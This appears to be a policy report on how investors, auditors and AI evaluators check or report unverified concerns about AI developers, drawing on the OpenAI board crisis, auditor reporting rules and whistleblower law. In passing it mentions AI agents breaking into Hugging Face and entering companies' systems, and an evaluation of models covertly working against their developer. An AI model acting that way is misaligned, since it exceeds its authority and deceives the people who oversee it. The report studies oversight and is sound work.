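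Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described his reaction when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*, he thought the board should have told him which incidents the charge was based on. His priority was to keep services running for Microsoft's customers, and he feared that OpenAI's staff would leave en masse. Republic World's *'Amateur City'* adds that he repeatedly asked board members for details but got no meaningful explanation.

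Within three days of the dismissal, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. Most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Venture investors also pressed for Altman's return, and one of them, Thrive Capital, had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed as interim chief executive, promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. Altman returned before the investigator could start, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

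#### Two readings of what the investors did

On the critical reading, investors rescued a chief executive before finding out whether he had misled his board. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge so that it could overrule commercial interests, but the people with the largest commercial interests helped reverse its decision in less than a week. Republic World reports that Nadella denied pressing the board to restore Altman, though Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026) reports that he acknowledged helping Altman return. Even if Nadella wanted only stability, Microsoft's offer to hire the entire staff made it almost impossible for the board to hold out.

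On a sympathetic reading, the investors had nothing to investigate because the board gave no statement, date or subject to support its charge. Nadella asked for these details, as a careful partner should, and the danger to Microsoft's customers was immediate. The board could have shown Microsoft its evidence in confidence, since Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, had written a long memo of complaints about him. Sutskever changed sides within days and later testified that he had feared the decision could destroy the company.

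The sympathetic reading explains why Microsoft didn't simply trust the board, but not why it couldn't wait for an investigator. Microsoft could have promised to keep OpenAI's services running whoever was in charge and asked for an inquiry before anyone decided Altman's future. It is uncertain whether the staff would have stayed for 30 days, and many wanted Altman back regardless of what Microsoft did.

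The investors acted quickly and at some expense, so none of this looks like diffusion of responsibility. But their aim was to end the crisis rather than to find out whether the charge was true.

#### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and collected more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions but not the report. The lawyers attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

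Outsiders learned from the summary that a law firm had investigated, but not which statements the lawyers examined or whether any were false. A chief executive could have misled the board in ways that would justify dismissing him but not require it, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether the board's charge was accurate.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in an interview two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Her account and the summary could both be right, though they seem to conflict. The directors may have worried less about any particular product than about whether they could trust what Altman told them about safety.

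At the 2026 trial, Sutskever testified under oath that he had voted for the dismissal because Altman was "not completely candid" with executives and directors. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She did not believe he was telling the truth. Her account is specific enough to check against the lawyers' records, but it concerns what Altman told her, not what he told the board.

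The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman had been candid with his directors.

### The test in India

One of the safety processes was a joint board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models before anyone deployed them. In June 2024 the *New York Times* published an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing the then-unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

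Microsoft first told the newspaper that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft corrected itself, confirming that some small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed those tests beforehand.

In this case, the concern was about the partner itself, Microsoft, which held the records that could settle the matter. Its first answer clearly denied a true claim, though this may have been an honest mistake by a spokesman who had asked the wrong team. Anyone who relied on that answer alone would have dismissed Kokotajlo's story. People who receive such a denial should ask who checked and which records they looked at.

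OpenAI's directors apparently learned about the test by chance. According to Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a biography of Altman, an employee stopped a director in a corridor after a board meeting and asked whether they knew about it. Altman had not mentioned it in the meeting, so the director, like an outside assessor, depended on somebody being willing to talk.

The joint board may have made it less clear who was responsible. People at OpenAI could have assumed that Microsoft would submit its own tests for review, and people at Microsoft could have assumed that a small test didn't need review or that OpenAI had already agreed. But Microsoft ran the test and could have stopped it without anyone's permission, so uncertainty at OpenAI doesn't explain what Microsoft did. No testimony about the Indian test was found in reports of the 2026 trial, and Murati's evidence concerns a different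 episode.

### Investors and the safety incidents of 2026

Little is public about how investors, underwriters and cloud providers responded when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or when models from four developers entered real companies' systems. We found no reports that these incidents led an investor to delay funding, an underwriter to demand an inquiry, or a cloud provider to restrict a developer's access to computing. We also found no stock-market disclosures about the incidents.

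The lack of a public response is weak evidence that investors and partners did nothing. An investor that questioned OpenAI about its agents would normally do so in private, and a new condition in a loan or a cloud contract might never become public. Large listed companies may also have judged the incidents too small to report. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet all own stakes in leading AI developers, but a break-in and some lost data at another company would barely affect their accounts.

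Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so they could have asked what went wrong in its cyber tests and made future support depend on the answer. This would have been awkward for Google because the same testing fault had affected its own Gemini model. An investor that also builds AI models may not want to set a standard it would have to meet too.

Shareholders have sued Microsoft over AI, but not over these incidents. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes an August 2026 lawsuit alleging that Microsoft's leaders promoted its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company violated copyright and fell behind competitors. The shareholders sued after the share price fell, and they would not have that reason to sue over an incident that endangered the public without lowering the share price.

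## Laws and professional rules on reporting a suspicion

An accountant auditing a listed American company has to investigate if they learn that it may have broken the law, but usually no rule requires an AI evaluator to act on the same information about a developer.

Anyone who hears a concern faces three separate legal questions: whether they must report it, whether they may report it if a contract forbids them to, and whether the law protects them if they report it and it turns out to be false. The answers often differ. A law can protect people who report without requiring anyone to do so, and an auditor who obeys a duty to report may still lose the client.

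### Auditors of listed American companies

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers any information an auditor comes across during an audit that suggests an illegal act "has or may have occurred". An illegal act is anything that violates a law or a regulation with the force of law, even if it has no effect on the accounts. The auditor then has to go through these steps:

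1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the effect on the accounts, including possible fines and damages.
2. As soon as practicable, it tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. It reports its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither senior management nor the board has dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion as a result.
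4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. It may resign instead of staying on, but it must send the report either way.

These last two steps address the temptation to leave a report to somebody else. The auditor may leave it to the company only if the auditor sees proof within a day that the company has reported. The section makes no exception for an auditor who assumes that the SEC already knows.

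The section also partly protects the auditor. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit over the findings in a report that the auditor sends to the SEC in this way, but the client can still replace the auditor, as happened to half of the auditors who exposed a fraud in Dyck and colleagues' sample. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send a report.

Auditors very rarely reach the final steps. According to the SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), the agency receives fewer than ten of these reports a year. Dyck and colleagues' later estimate is that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, or about 275 of the companies they studied. That estimate covers an earlier period, and many auditors will have known nothing about the fraud. Some boards probably fixed the problem to keep it from reaching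 the SEC, in which case the duty worked without producing a report. But an auditor who doesn't want to report can also stop at the first step by deciding that an illegal act is unlikely, and we can't tell from the number of reports how often this happens.

Section 10A applies only to companies that have registered securities with the SEC, have applied to register them, or must file regular reports for another reason. A privately held AI developer could therefore be outside its scope until it prepares to sell shares to the public. Even then, the duty would apply to the firm that audits its accounts, not to anyone who tests its models.

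### The accountants' international code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics for accountants worldwide. Its rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR) took effect in 2017. IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) explains that, after scandals such as Enron's, regulators and others worried that the duty of confidentiality was keeping accountants from reporting lawbreaking to the authorities, and that auditors who suspected a client were simply resigning.

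The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) sets rules for its members in its *Code of Ethics* (2026). The rules apply as soon as an auditor suspects that a client has broken the law or might do so, including when the information comes from somebody else. The auditor must find out more and discuss the matter with management, usually at least one level above the people involved. If management itself seems to be involved, the auditor must go to the board. The auditor must advise them to put things right, judge whether they have responded properly, and decide whether the public interest requires anything further. The auditor must also record what they considered and decided.

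Unless a law requires a report, the accountant decides whether to tell an authority. The code permits disclosure despite the duty of confidentiality if no law forbids it and the accountant acts in good faith. The accountant should consider how much harm the matter could do, whether any authority could investigate it, and whether the law offers credible protection against liability and retaliation. In exceptional cases, an accountant who has reason to believe that an imminent breach would cause substantial harm may tell the authority immediately.

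Under the code, resigning over a suspicion does not replace other action the accountant ought to take. If the next accountant asks, the one who left must pass on the relevant facts about the suspicion, even if the client objects, unless the law forbids it. AI evaluators have no equivalent rule. If an evaluator stopped working with a developer over a concern, its confidentiality agreement might well prevent it from telling its replacement why.

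NOCLAR would apply to an accountant whom a developer hired to examine its safety controls, because it covers other professional services as well as audits. It wouldn't apply to a METR researcher who wasn't an accountant. It also doesn't cover lawbreaking by a company that an accountant is examining for somebody else, such as an investor. If an investor had hired accountants to examine Builder.ai before investing, and they had found signs of fraud, the code would only have stated that they might find its guidance helpful.

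IESBA (2026) was reviewing in April whether the rules achieve what it intended.

### Bank auditors after BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991. In Hansard (1994), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a minister calls it perhaps the largest fraud in the history of banking. Auditors already had a legal right to report relevant information about a bank to the Bank of England. Sir Thomas Bingham, who led the official inquiry, recommended making this a duty, and the government agreed.

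According to The Independent, accountants' professional bodies already required their members to report such concerns, and few people objected to making this a legal requirement. Ministers told Parliament that Bingham's report did not try to judge how BCCI's auditors had carried out their duties (Hansard, 1992). His recommendation therefore isn't evidence that the auditors had kept quiet because reporting was optional.

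The government's first draft would have made auditors report any information they believed relevant to whether a bank still met the conditions for its licence, according to Hansard (1993). The current rule, in Better Regulation's *Regulation 2 Circumstances in which an auditor is to communicate* (2017), depends on what the auditor "reasonably believes", and requires the auditor to inform one of three financial regulators. ICAEW's *Auditors' obligations to report to the FCA* explains that the duty covers a belief that a financial firm has broken, or may have broken, a relevant requirement. The duty continues after the auditor's appointment ends, even if the auditor resigns.

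| Rule | What triggers it | What the auditor must do first | When the regulator hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | Information that an illegal act has or may have occurred | Assess whether it is likely | After the board has failed to deal with a material illegal act |
| NOCLAR | A suspicion that the client has broken the law or might do so | Find out more and talk to management | If the accountant decides to tell it, or another law requires a report |
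| UK duty | A reasonable belief that there has been or may be a breach | Tell the regulator | Without waiting for the board to act |

Under Section 10A and NOCLAR, even a slight suspicion requires the auditor to act, but at first only to find out more. The British duty to report to the regulator applies once the auditor has a reasonable belief. None of these rules lets an auditor ignore an allegation just because it is unproven. A rule for AI evaluators could similarly require them to check a rumour without requiring them to report it.

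### Reporting despite a contract

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, no one may impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The person doesn't need to show that a breach occurred.

OpenAI faced complaints about this kind of restriction in 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that insiders said OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such reports, and it published its policy on raising concerns a few months later.

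Under the rule, if a developer falsely told investors that it had tested every model it released, a researcher who learned of this could tell the SEC even if the evaluator's contract forbade it. But the rule gives the researcher no right to tell the press, another evaluator or a regulator of another industry, and it doesn't cover a dangerous problem that could not have misled an investor.

When someone's information leads to a large penalty, the SEC can pay them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. It generally doesn't pay auditors for information they learn in an audit required by the securities laws, because auditors already have a duty to deal with suspected lawbreaking. There are exceptions, for example once 120 days have passed since the auditor gave the information to the audit committee.

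This restriction on auditors wouldn't apply to most AI evaluators, since they don't audit accounts. However, the SEC also restricts awards for people at firms that a company has hired to investigate possible lawbreaking. Rewards seem to have encouraged healthcare employees to expose fraud. They could encourage evaluators to report concerns too, but they would also give a developer another reason to deny access to people who could earn millions by reporting it.

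### Europe's test of reasonable grounds

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report information if they had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time, that it was true and concerned a breach the directive covers. They keep this protection if the information turns out to be false, unless they knew it was false when they reported it. The directive doesn't require anyone to report.

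Besides employees, the EU Whistleblower Directive can protect self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and people who work for a developer's suppliers, if they learned of the breach through their work or a similar connection with the company. An embedded assessor would probably qualify. Shareholders can qualify only as individuals, because the directive defines a reporting person as a human being, so an investment fund would have to rely on the people who work for it to make a report.

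Since August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A person can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive response within three months. These deadlines should help people who expect a report to be ignored, which both the doctors and the whistleblowers in the earlier surveys commonly gave as a reason for staying silent.

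People who go public have less protection. They are generally protected only if they first reported to an authority and it did not respond adequately in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to think that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority would not deal with the report properly. A researcher who posted a colleague's rumour online would therefore have much less protection than one who had sent it to the regulator.

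#### How strong is a reasonable belief?

The directive and the American rules both require belief, but neither specifies a minimum probability. In the earlier illustration, a serious concern with an 11% chance of being true was worth reporting if only one person had heard it. Someone who thinks a claim is that unlikely hardly believes it, so the law may not protect some reports that would do more good than harm on average.

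Careful wording can reduce this problem. A researcher may doubt that a developer skipped a test but be quite sure that an employee said so. The researcher can report what the employee said, explain how the employee would know, and add that nobody has checked. This report is accurate even if the employee was mistaken, and the authority learns from it what to look for. Getting legal advice first is still safest, because an authority or a court might ask whether the researcher believed that a breach had occurred, not just that somebody had alleged one.

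### Whom the AI laws cover

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and protects some of their employees who report dangers. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill. As Transformer notes, SB 1047 defined employees more broadly than SB 53 does and set a lower bar for the information they could disclose. SB 1047's definition included contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on assessing risk. SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

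That excludes outside evaluators, cloud providers and investors, as well as developers' employees in other jobs. General employment law may protect those employees, and it may protect an evaluator's researcher from retaliation by the evaluator. But the evaluator depends on the developer, and the bigger risk is usually that the developer will drop it, which a law against dismissing employees won't prevent.

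| Law or proposal | Outside evaluators | Individual contractors | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably | Yes | Individual shareholders |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those who counted as contractors or advisers | Yes, if they assessed risk | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill, introduced in 2025) | Unclear for organisations | Yes | No |
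| Ganz and Koch's recommendations | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

Ganz and Koch, who work on AI whistleblowing and policy, recommend that laws protect organisations that assess AI risks and the people who work for them. They suggest that legislators write "persons" instead of "individuals", since an organisation can be a person in law. They also want laws to invalidate confidentiality agreements that prevent a protected report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), supports "safe harbors for third-party evaluators", which would shield them from some legal consequences of their work.

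Two of Ganz and Koch's other suggestions affect outsiders who hear the same concern. They propose protecting a report even if somebody has already disclosed the information. Otherwise, a second evaluator could lose its protection because a first one had spoken, and would have a good legal reason to leave the matter to others. They also want the law to cover concerns people raise as part of their normal work. Without this, a developer could argue that a safety evaluator who reported a danger was just doing its job and therefore wasn't a whistleblower.

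Even these recommendations do not cover investors. A large investor can afford lawyers and negotiate its own right to speak, but a small shareholder, or a fund employee who disagrees with the fund's managers, can do neither.

### The misdescribed safety test

Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical case is bound by contract to confidentiality and has heard the employee's claim that the system card misdescribes the cyberattack test, but has not seen the logs.

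#### An evaluator in California

The evaluator has no duty to report. It isn't auditing the developer's accounts, so Section 10A doesn't apply, and NOCLAR applies only to accountants.

Whether an external evaluator or partner may report a suspicion depends on which law the developer might have broken. SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Ganz and Koch summarise the threshold for catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

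They also point out that the law lists particular ways a catastrophe might come about, and the cyberattacks it lists are those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The missing test was whether the model would help a person *plan* an attack, so a false claim about the test might fall outside this part of the law even if the danger were just as great.

Even if SB 53 applied, its whistleblower protection wouldn't cover the evaluator, though it might cover the employee who ran the test. This gives the evaluator a defensible reason to leave the report to the employee, but the employee may have come to the evaluator because they were afraid to report the concern themselves.

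The evaluator's staff could also go to the SEC under Rule 21F-17 if the false claim might have misled investors. A federal trade-secrets law gives individuals immunity if they disclose a secret to the government in confidence, solely to report or investigate suspected lawbreaking. The developer could still decline to invite the evaluator back, and a court might not excuse the evaluator for breaking the contract over a rumour that turned out to be false.

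#### An evaluator in the EU

An evaluator in Paris would have no general duty to report either, but its staff would be much better protected. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to keep technical documents that regulators can demand. If the developer had skipped a required test, or had repeated the false claim in those documents, it would probably have broken the law.

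A researcher with reasonable grounds to believe this could tell the EU's AI Office or a national authority despite the contract, and would be protected even if the developer turned out to have run the test. The directive also gives some protection to the researcher's own company, and it treats cancelling a contract early as a possible form of retaliation. Retaliation would be much harder to prove if the developer let the contract run out and then chose a different evaluator.

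The case would be weaker if the developer had given regulators the correct information and the only error was in the public system card. The AI Act might not cover that error. The researcher could still argue that they had reasonable grounds to think it did, since an outsider can't be expected to know what the developer sent to regulators.

In both places, if the researcher could see from the logs that nobody had tested the final version, they would no longer depend on the employee's word, and the report would be less likely to expose the employee. But none of these laws gives the evaluator a right to see the logs.

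### Dangers that break no law

Section 10A, NOCLAR and the British duty apply only when someone may have broken a law or regulation. If no law required the developer to run the test or covered how it described the test, an auditor under similar rules would have nothing to report. Many whistleblower protections also cover only reports of lawbreaking, and Ganz and Koch point out that nobody can report a violation "when no law exists to violate".

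Many serious concerns about AI would fall into this gap. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, for example, examines whether models covertly work against their developer. Evidence that they do could be alarming even if nobody at OpenAI had done anything illegal. The same is true if managers overrule a safety team or a developer breaks a voluntary promise of access. In the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, outsiders may care more about whether the dismissals were punishment for warning about safety than about whether they were legal.

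Laws can avoid this problem by protecting reports of danger as well as crime. According to Ganz and Koch, a few US states protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 53 also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger, but only if the danger arises from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The federal bill introduced in 2025 would protect reports that a developer failed to respond properly to a serious danger.

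A duty to report danger would be harder to write than a right to report it. An auditor can look up whether bribery is illegal, but specialists disagree about which AI models are dangerous. An evaluator could be punished for failing to report a risk that it had honestly judged to be small. A narrower duty might work better, such as requiring evaluators to report a developer that they reasonably believe has misdescribed a safety test. Somebody could check whether the description was accurate without having to decide how dangerous the model was.

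Some false safety claims may already be illegal under laws that are not specific to AI. Consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors. These laws may apply even in a country with no AI act, although an evaluator would probably need a lawyer to find out whether they do.

### Objections to a duty to report

If the law penalises evaluators for failing to report a concern but not for raising a false alarm, they may report everything to protect themselves. Regulators could then waste time on rumours and miss serious cases, and developers could suffer from allegations that a short enquiry would have disproved.

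The risk of overwhelming a regulator with false reports depends on what the duty requires. In the earlier illustration, where 20 of 100 allegations were true, outsiders who checked first reported about 16 true ones and 4 false ones. A duty to report every suspicion would catch the other four true ones, but it would also send the regulator 76 more false reports. Section 10A has not overwhelmed the SEC, which receives fewer than ten reports a year under it. But it requires a report only after an auditor has found a material illegal act and the board has failed to deal with it, so its record is little evidence of what a broader duty would do.

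Another objection is that developers would tell evaluators less. Accountants raised the same worry about their own code. According to IESBA's *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2016), several commenters on the draft feared that clients would trust their auditors less and share less information. Others expected no harm, or thought auditors would become more useful to managers who wanted to know about problems.

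The board replied that if letting accountants override confidentiality made clients secretive, this would already have happened in countries where the law requires accountants to report matters such as money laundering. It added that managers trying to hide their own part in something illegal were unlikely to tell the auditor about it, whatever the code said.

These replies are less convincing when applied to AI evaluators. A listed company must have an auditor even if it dislikes the auditor's duty to report, but many developers can stop inviting evaluators. The second reply also doesn't account for employees who have nothing to hide but aren't sure whether something is wrong. An engineer might mention an odd test result to an assessor over lunch, but keep quiet if the assessor had to report every suspicion to the government. Assessors would then lose the informal remarks that often help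 them decide where to look.

A duty to check would do less damage than a duty to report, because the engineer's remark would at first lead only to a request for logs. The law would also need to give the evaluator a right to see those logs. Otherwise, the developer could refuse to provide them, and the evaluator would be unable to carry out the check the law required.

Some commenters on IESBA's draft also feared that accountants would lose work to competitors not bound by the code. Developers could likewise choose evaluators from a profession or country without a duty to report. A law could prevent this by applying the duty to anyone who evaluates a sufficiently powerful model, whatever their profession, but it would be hard to enforce against evaluators abroad.

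Professions also tend to resist new duties of this kind. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of listed American companies, proposed to strengthen their obligations to identify, evaluate and communicate possible lawbreaking by clients. Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year* describes opposition from audit firms, state accounting societies and the US Chamber of Commerce. In November 2024 the board said it would take no further action on the proposal that year (Ho 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). AI evaluators might be more receptive, since many already want more power to speak. But those that depend on a developer's invitation would have the most to lose if the duty came without guaranteed access.

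## Procedures that would get a concern checked or reported

Even without a law, an evaluator can decide who in its office handles rumours, and a developer can agree in advance which records it will hand over. These procedures only help if they address the reason for silence. For example, naming a person to handle rumours does little if the evaluator stays silent because it fears losing access.

### One person who owns each concern

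When several staff members hear the same concern, each may leave it to the others to raise. An evaluator can prevent this by naming one person who must decide what happens to every concern, and a deputy for when that person is away or personally involved.

1. Anyone who hears a concern tells the owner the same day, even if a colleague has probably done so already.
2. The owner writes down the exact claim, the date, whether the source saw the problem firsthand, and which record would settle it. The entry leaves out the source's name.
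3. The owner sorts the concern by how serious it would be if true and how easily somebody can check it.
4. The owner sets a date for a decision.
5. By that date, the owner has the concern checked, passes it on or closes it, and writes down why.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious if true** | Request the record now | Escalate it as an open question |
| **Minor if true** | Include it in the next routine request | Close it, but reopen it if a similar concern arrives |

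The table leaves out likelihood because a quick check is often worthwhile even when a serious claim is probably false. In the earlier illustration, a lone hearer who thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true expects a net gain of 10 from reporting it immediately. Checking first and reporting only what the check supports raises the expected gain to about 15. That increase of about 5 is more than twice the direct cost of making a report.

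There is little evidence for naming an owner for each concern. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. But signing a report doesn't make anyone answerable for a rumour that was left out of it. American hospital doctors reported unfit colleagues more often than doctors in small practices did, perhaps because hospitals have clearer procedures. Nobody seems to have tested whether a log or a deadline leads evaluators to check more concerns.

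Several organisations may work on one assessment, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can dilute accountability, and want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit. They acknowledge that the lead could be one in name only, with a subcontractor doing the real work.

Charnock and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the bias that comes from working closely with a developer: rotating evaluators between reviews, and having colleagues who work outside the developer review the findings. Rotation is difficult when few people have the right skills. It would be easier to have an outside colleague read the closed entries in the log. This could also expose an owner who dismisses every awkward concern as impossible to check.

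The log can endanger a source if the developer reads it. Embedded assessors often use the developer's laptops, and their contracts may let the developer inspect their notes, so the evaluator should keep the log on its own systems. If the contract forbids taking notes away, the owner can record only the question to ask, such as "Which version of the model did each test use?" That question reveals nothing confidential and doesn't mention a conversation.

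### A right to ask for the record

A person assigned to check a concern by a deadline may still be unable to do so if the developer ignores their request for access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators receive the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or, where appropriate, senior alignment researchers. The developer should also grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator.

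A specific reason for refusing a request is useful because the evaluator can respond to it. If the developer says that a test log contains training secrets, the evaluator can ask for a copy showing only the date and the model version. If a company refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company, with a fair process for settling disputes. Financial auditing standards already allow something similar. As with attestations, however, a refusal is weak evidence if the company refuses most requests.

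Evaluators may also run out of time to check a concern, for example if an employee mentions it on the last day of a three-week visit. METR and Redwood originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and got six days only because OpenAI agreed to two more visits. Charnock and colleagues prefer to have evaluators present continuously, like the inspectors the US nuclear regulator stations at each power plant. Evaluators could then also confirm that the developer had fixed a problem, but they would need more staff and might grow too close to the people they assess.

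### Escalation in three tiers

Some hearers stay silent because they think nobody will act, or because they don't know whom to tell. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer and evaluator agree on a route before the assessment starts:

1. The evaluator reports significant concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person is formally accountable for reviewing them and overseeing the response.
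2. Particularly serious or unresolved concerns go to an independent oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. In exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body. The agreement can specify in advance which body, what would justify the report, and what the evaluator must still leave out.

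A developer that wants to fix a problem may not need escalation tiers. METR's public account of its assessment at Anthropic describes no formal escalation process, yet Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored. The tiers matter most when a developer refuses to act, but the pilots provide little evidence about how well the tiers would work in that case.

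Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The third tier may be hard to establish because, while assessments are voluntary, a developer can decline to host evaluators who might report it to the government. The senior employee may want to play down a difficult finding, or may lack the authority to make the company act on it. The oversight body helps only if it is independent and can compel action. An evaluator may not learn until its next visit whether the developer did anything. Charnock and colleagues also do not specify which criteria should trigger escalation.

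Escalation tiers are designed mainly for findings, which makes them hard to use for unverified concerns. An evaluator that has heard only an employee's remark has no finding, and could wait indefinitely to get one. One solution would be to escalate the request for a record automatically if the developer hasn't produced it by the agreed date. Nobody would have to judge whether the rumour is serious enough to escalate, and the evaluator would report only that it asked for a record and didn't get it. A developer could still stall by sending an incomplete document at each tier.

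The evaluator also needs a way to report a concern without going through anyone involved in it. An allegation about the senior safety employee should go straight to the oversight body, much as the accountants' code directs auditors to the board when management is implicated.

Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators to be able to report serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. This would protect an evaluator whose manager had closed a concern too readily. They also suggest a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They admit that whistleblowing protections could increase a developer's legal liability, and that it may be hard to decide which information to cover.

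### Lowering assurance without repeating an allegation

Even if an auditor is afraid of accusing someone wrongly, or its contract forbids it to repeat what an employee said, it can decline to vouch for something it couldn't check. The four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose make this possible, because each report has to state how much assurance it gives. The last column below applies their descriptions to the hypothetical system card, which may misdescribe a cyberattack test.

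| Level | What auditors do | Would they notice the missing test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Probably not |
| 2. Moderate | Spend months repeating a sample of the company's tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | Yes, if the test is in their sample and the records are honest |
| 3. High | Examine any system or decision over several years, and review major decisions as the company makes them | Very probably |
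| 4. Very high | Check continuously for deliberate deception, using logs that reveal tampering | Almost certainly |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level $1 million or more. Even the more expensive audit could miss a misdescribed test. If a system card describes 20 tests, one of them inaccurately, and the auditor examines five at random, there is a 75% chance that the inaccurate one isn't among them. A tip from an employee is valuable because the auditor then knows which test to examine.

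Asking only for the suspect test, however, would show the developer that someone had tipped off the auditor. The auditor could instead request records for five of the 20 tests, including the suspect one. If the developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance of a tip, seeing that test on the list raises its estimate only to about 17%, because a random sample of five would include the test a quarter of the time. Requesting the records of all 20 tests would reveal nothing about whether there was a tip.

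If the developer refuses, the auditor can exclude the tests from its conclusions, give less assurance, or give no opinion. Brundage and colleagues want the report to explain any exclusion, including a denial of access. The auditor could do this without accusing anyone or mentioning the employee: "We asked which model version each published test used. The company did not provide the records, so we give no assurance about these results."

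In the theoretical illustration, five parties hear a concern that they think is 20% likely to be true. Removing the penalty for a false accusation cuts the chance that none of them acts from 42% to about 6%. This assumes that withholding assurance does as much good as making a report, which is optimistic, and the auditor may still fear losing the client.

Assurance can lapse without anyone raising a concern. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to be flagged or downgraded when one of them changes materially. If the cyberattack test covered only an earlier version, the developer would have to show that the result still applied. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count.

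Readers will ignore reservations if auditors attach them to everything, and a developer that dislikes a reservation may look for an easier auditor. Because an auditor could also downgrade a company unfairly, Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct errors, include company responses in the record where appropriate, and send unresolved disagreements to a process such as arbitration.

### Information escrow

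An information escrow can help when each person who hears a concern has too little evidence to act alone or is afraid to go first. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, designed one mainly for allegations of sexual harassment at universities. A student deposits an allegation with a trusted agent, who keeps it confidential unless another student deposits one against the same person. The agent then sends both to the authorities. Neither student knows when she makes her deposit whether she is the first, and either can still file an ordinary complaint at any time.

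This means accusers don't have to come forward alone, and it makes the second allegation harder to dismiss as a copy of the first. It also preserves an account written soon after the event. According to Marginal Revolution's *Conditional assurance contracts for reporting sexual assault* (2014), a nonprofit was then developing Callisto, a reporting system for American campuses based on this idea.

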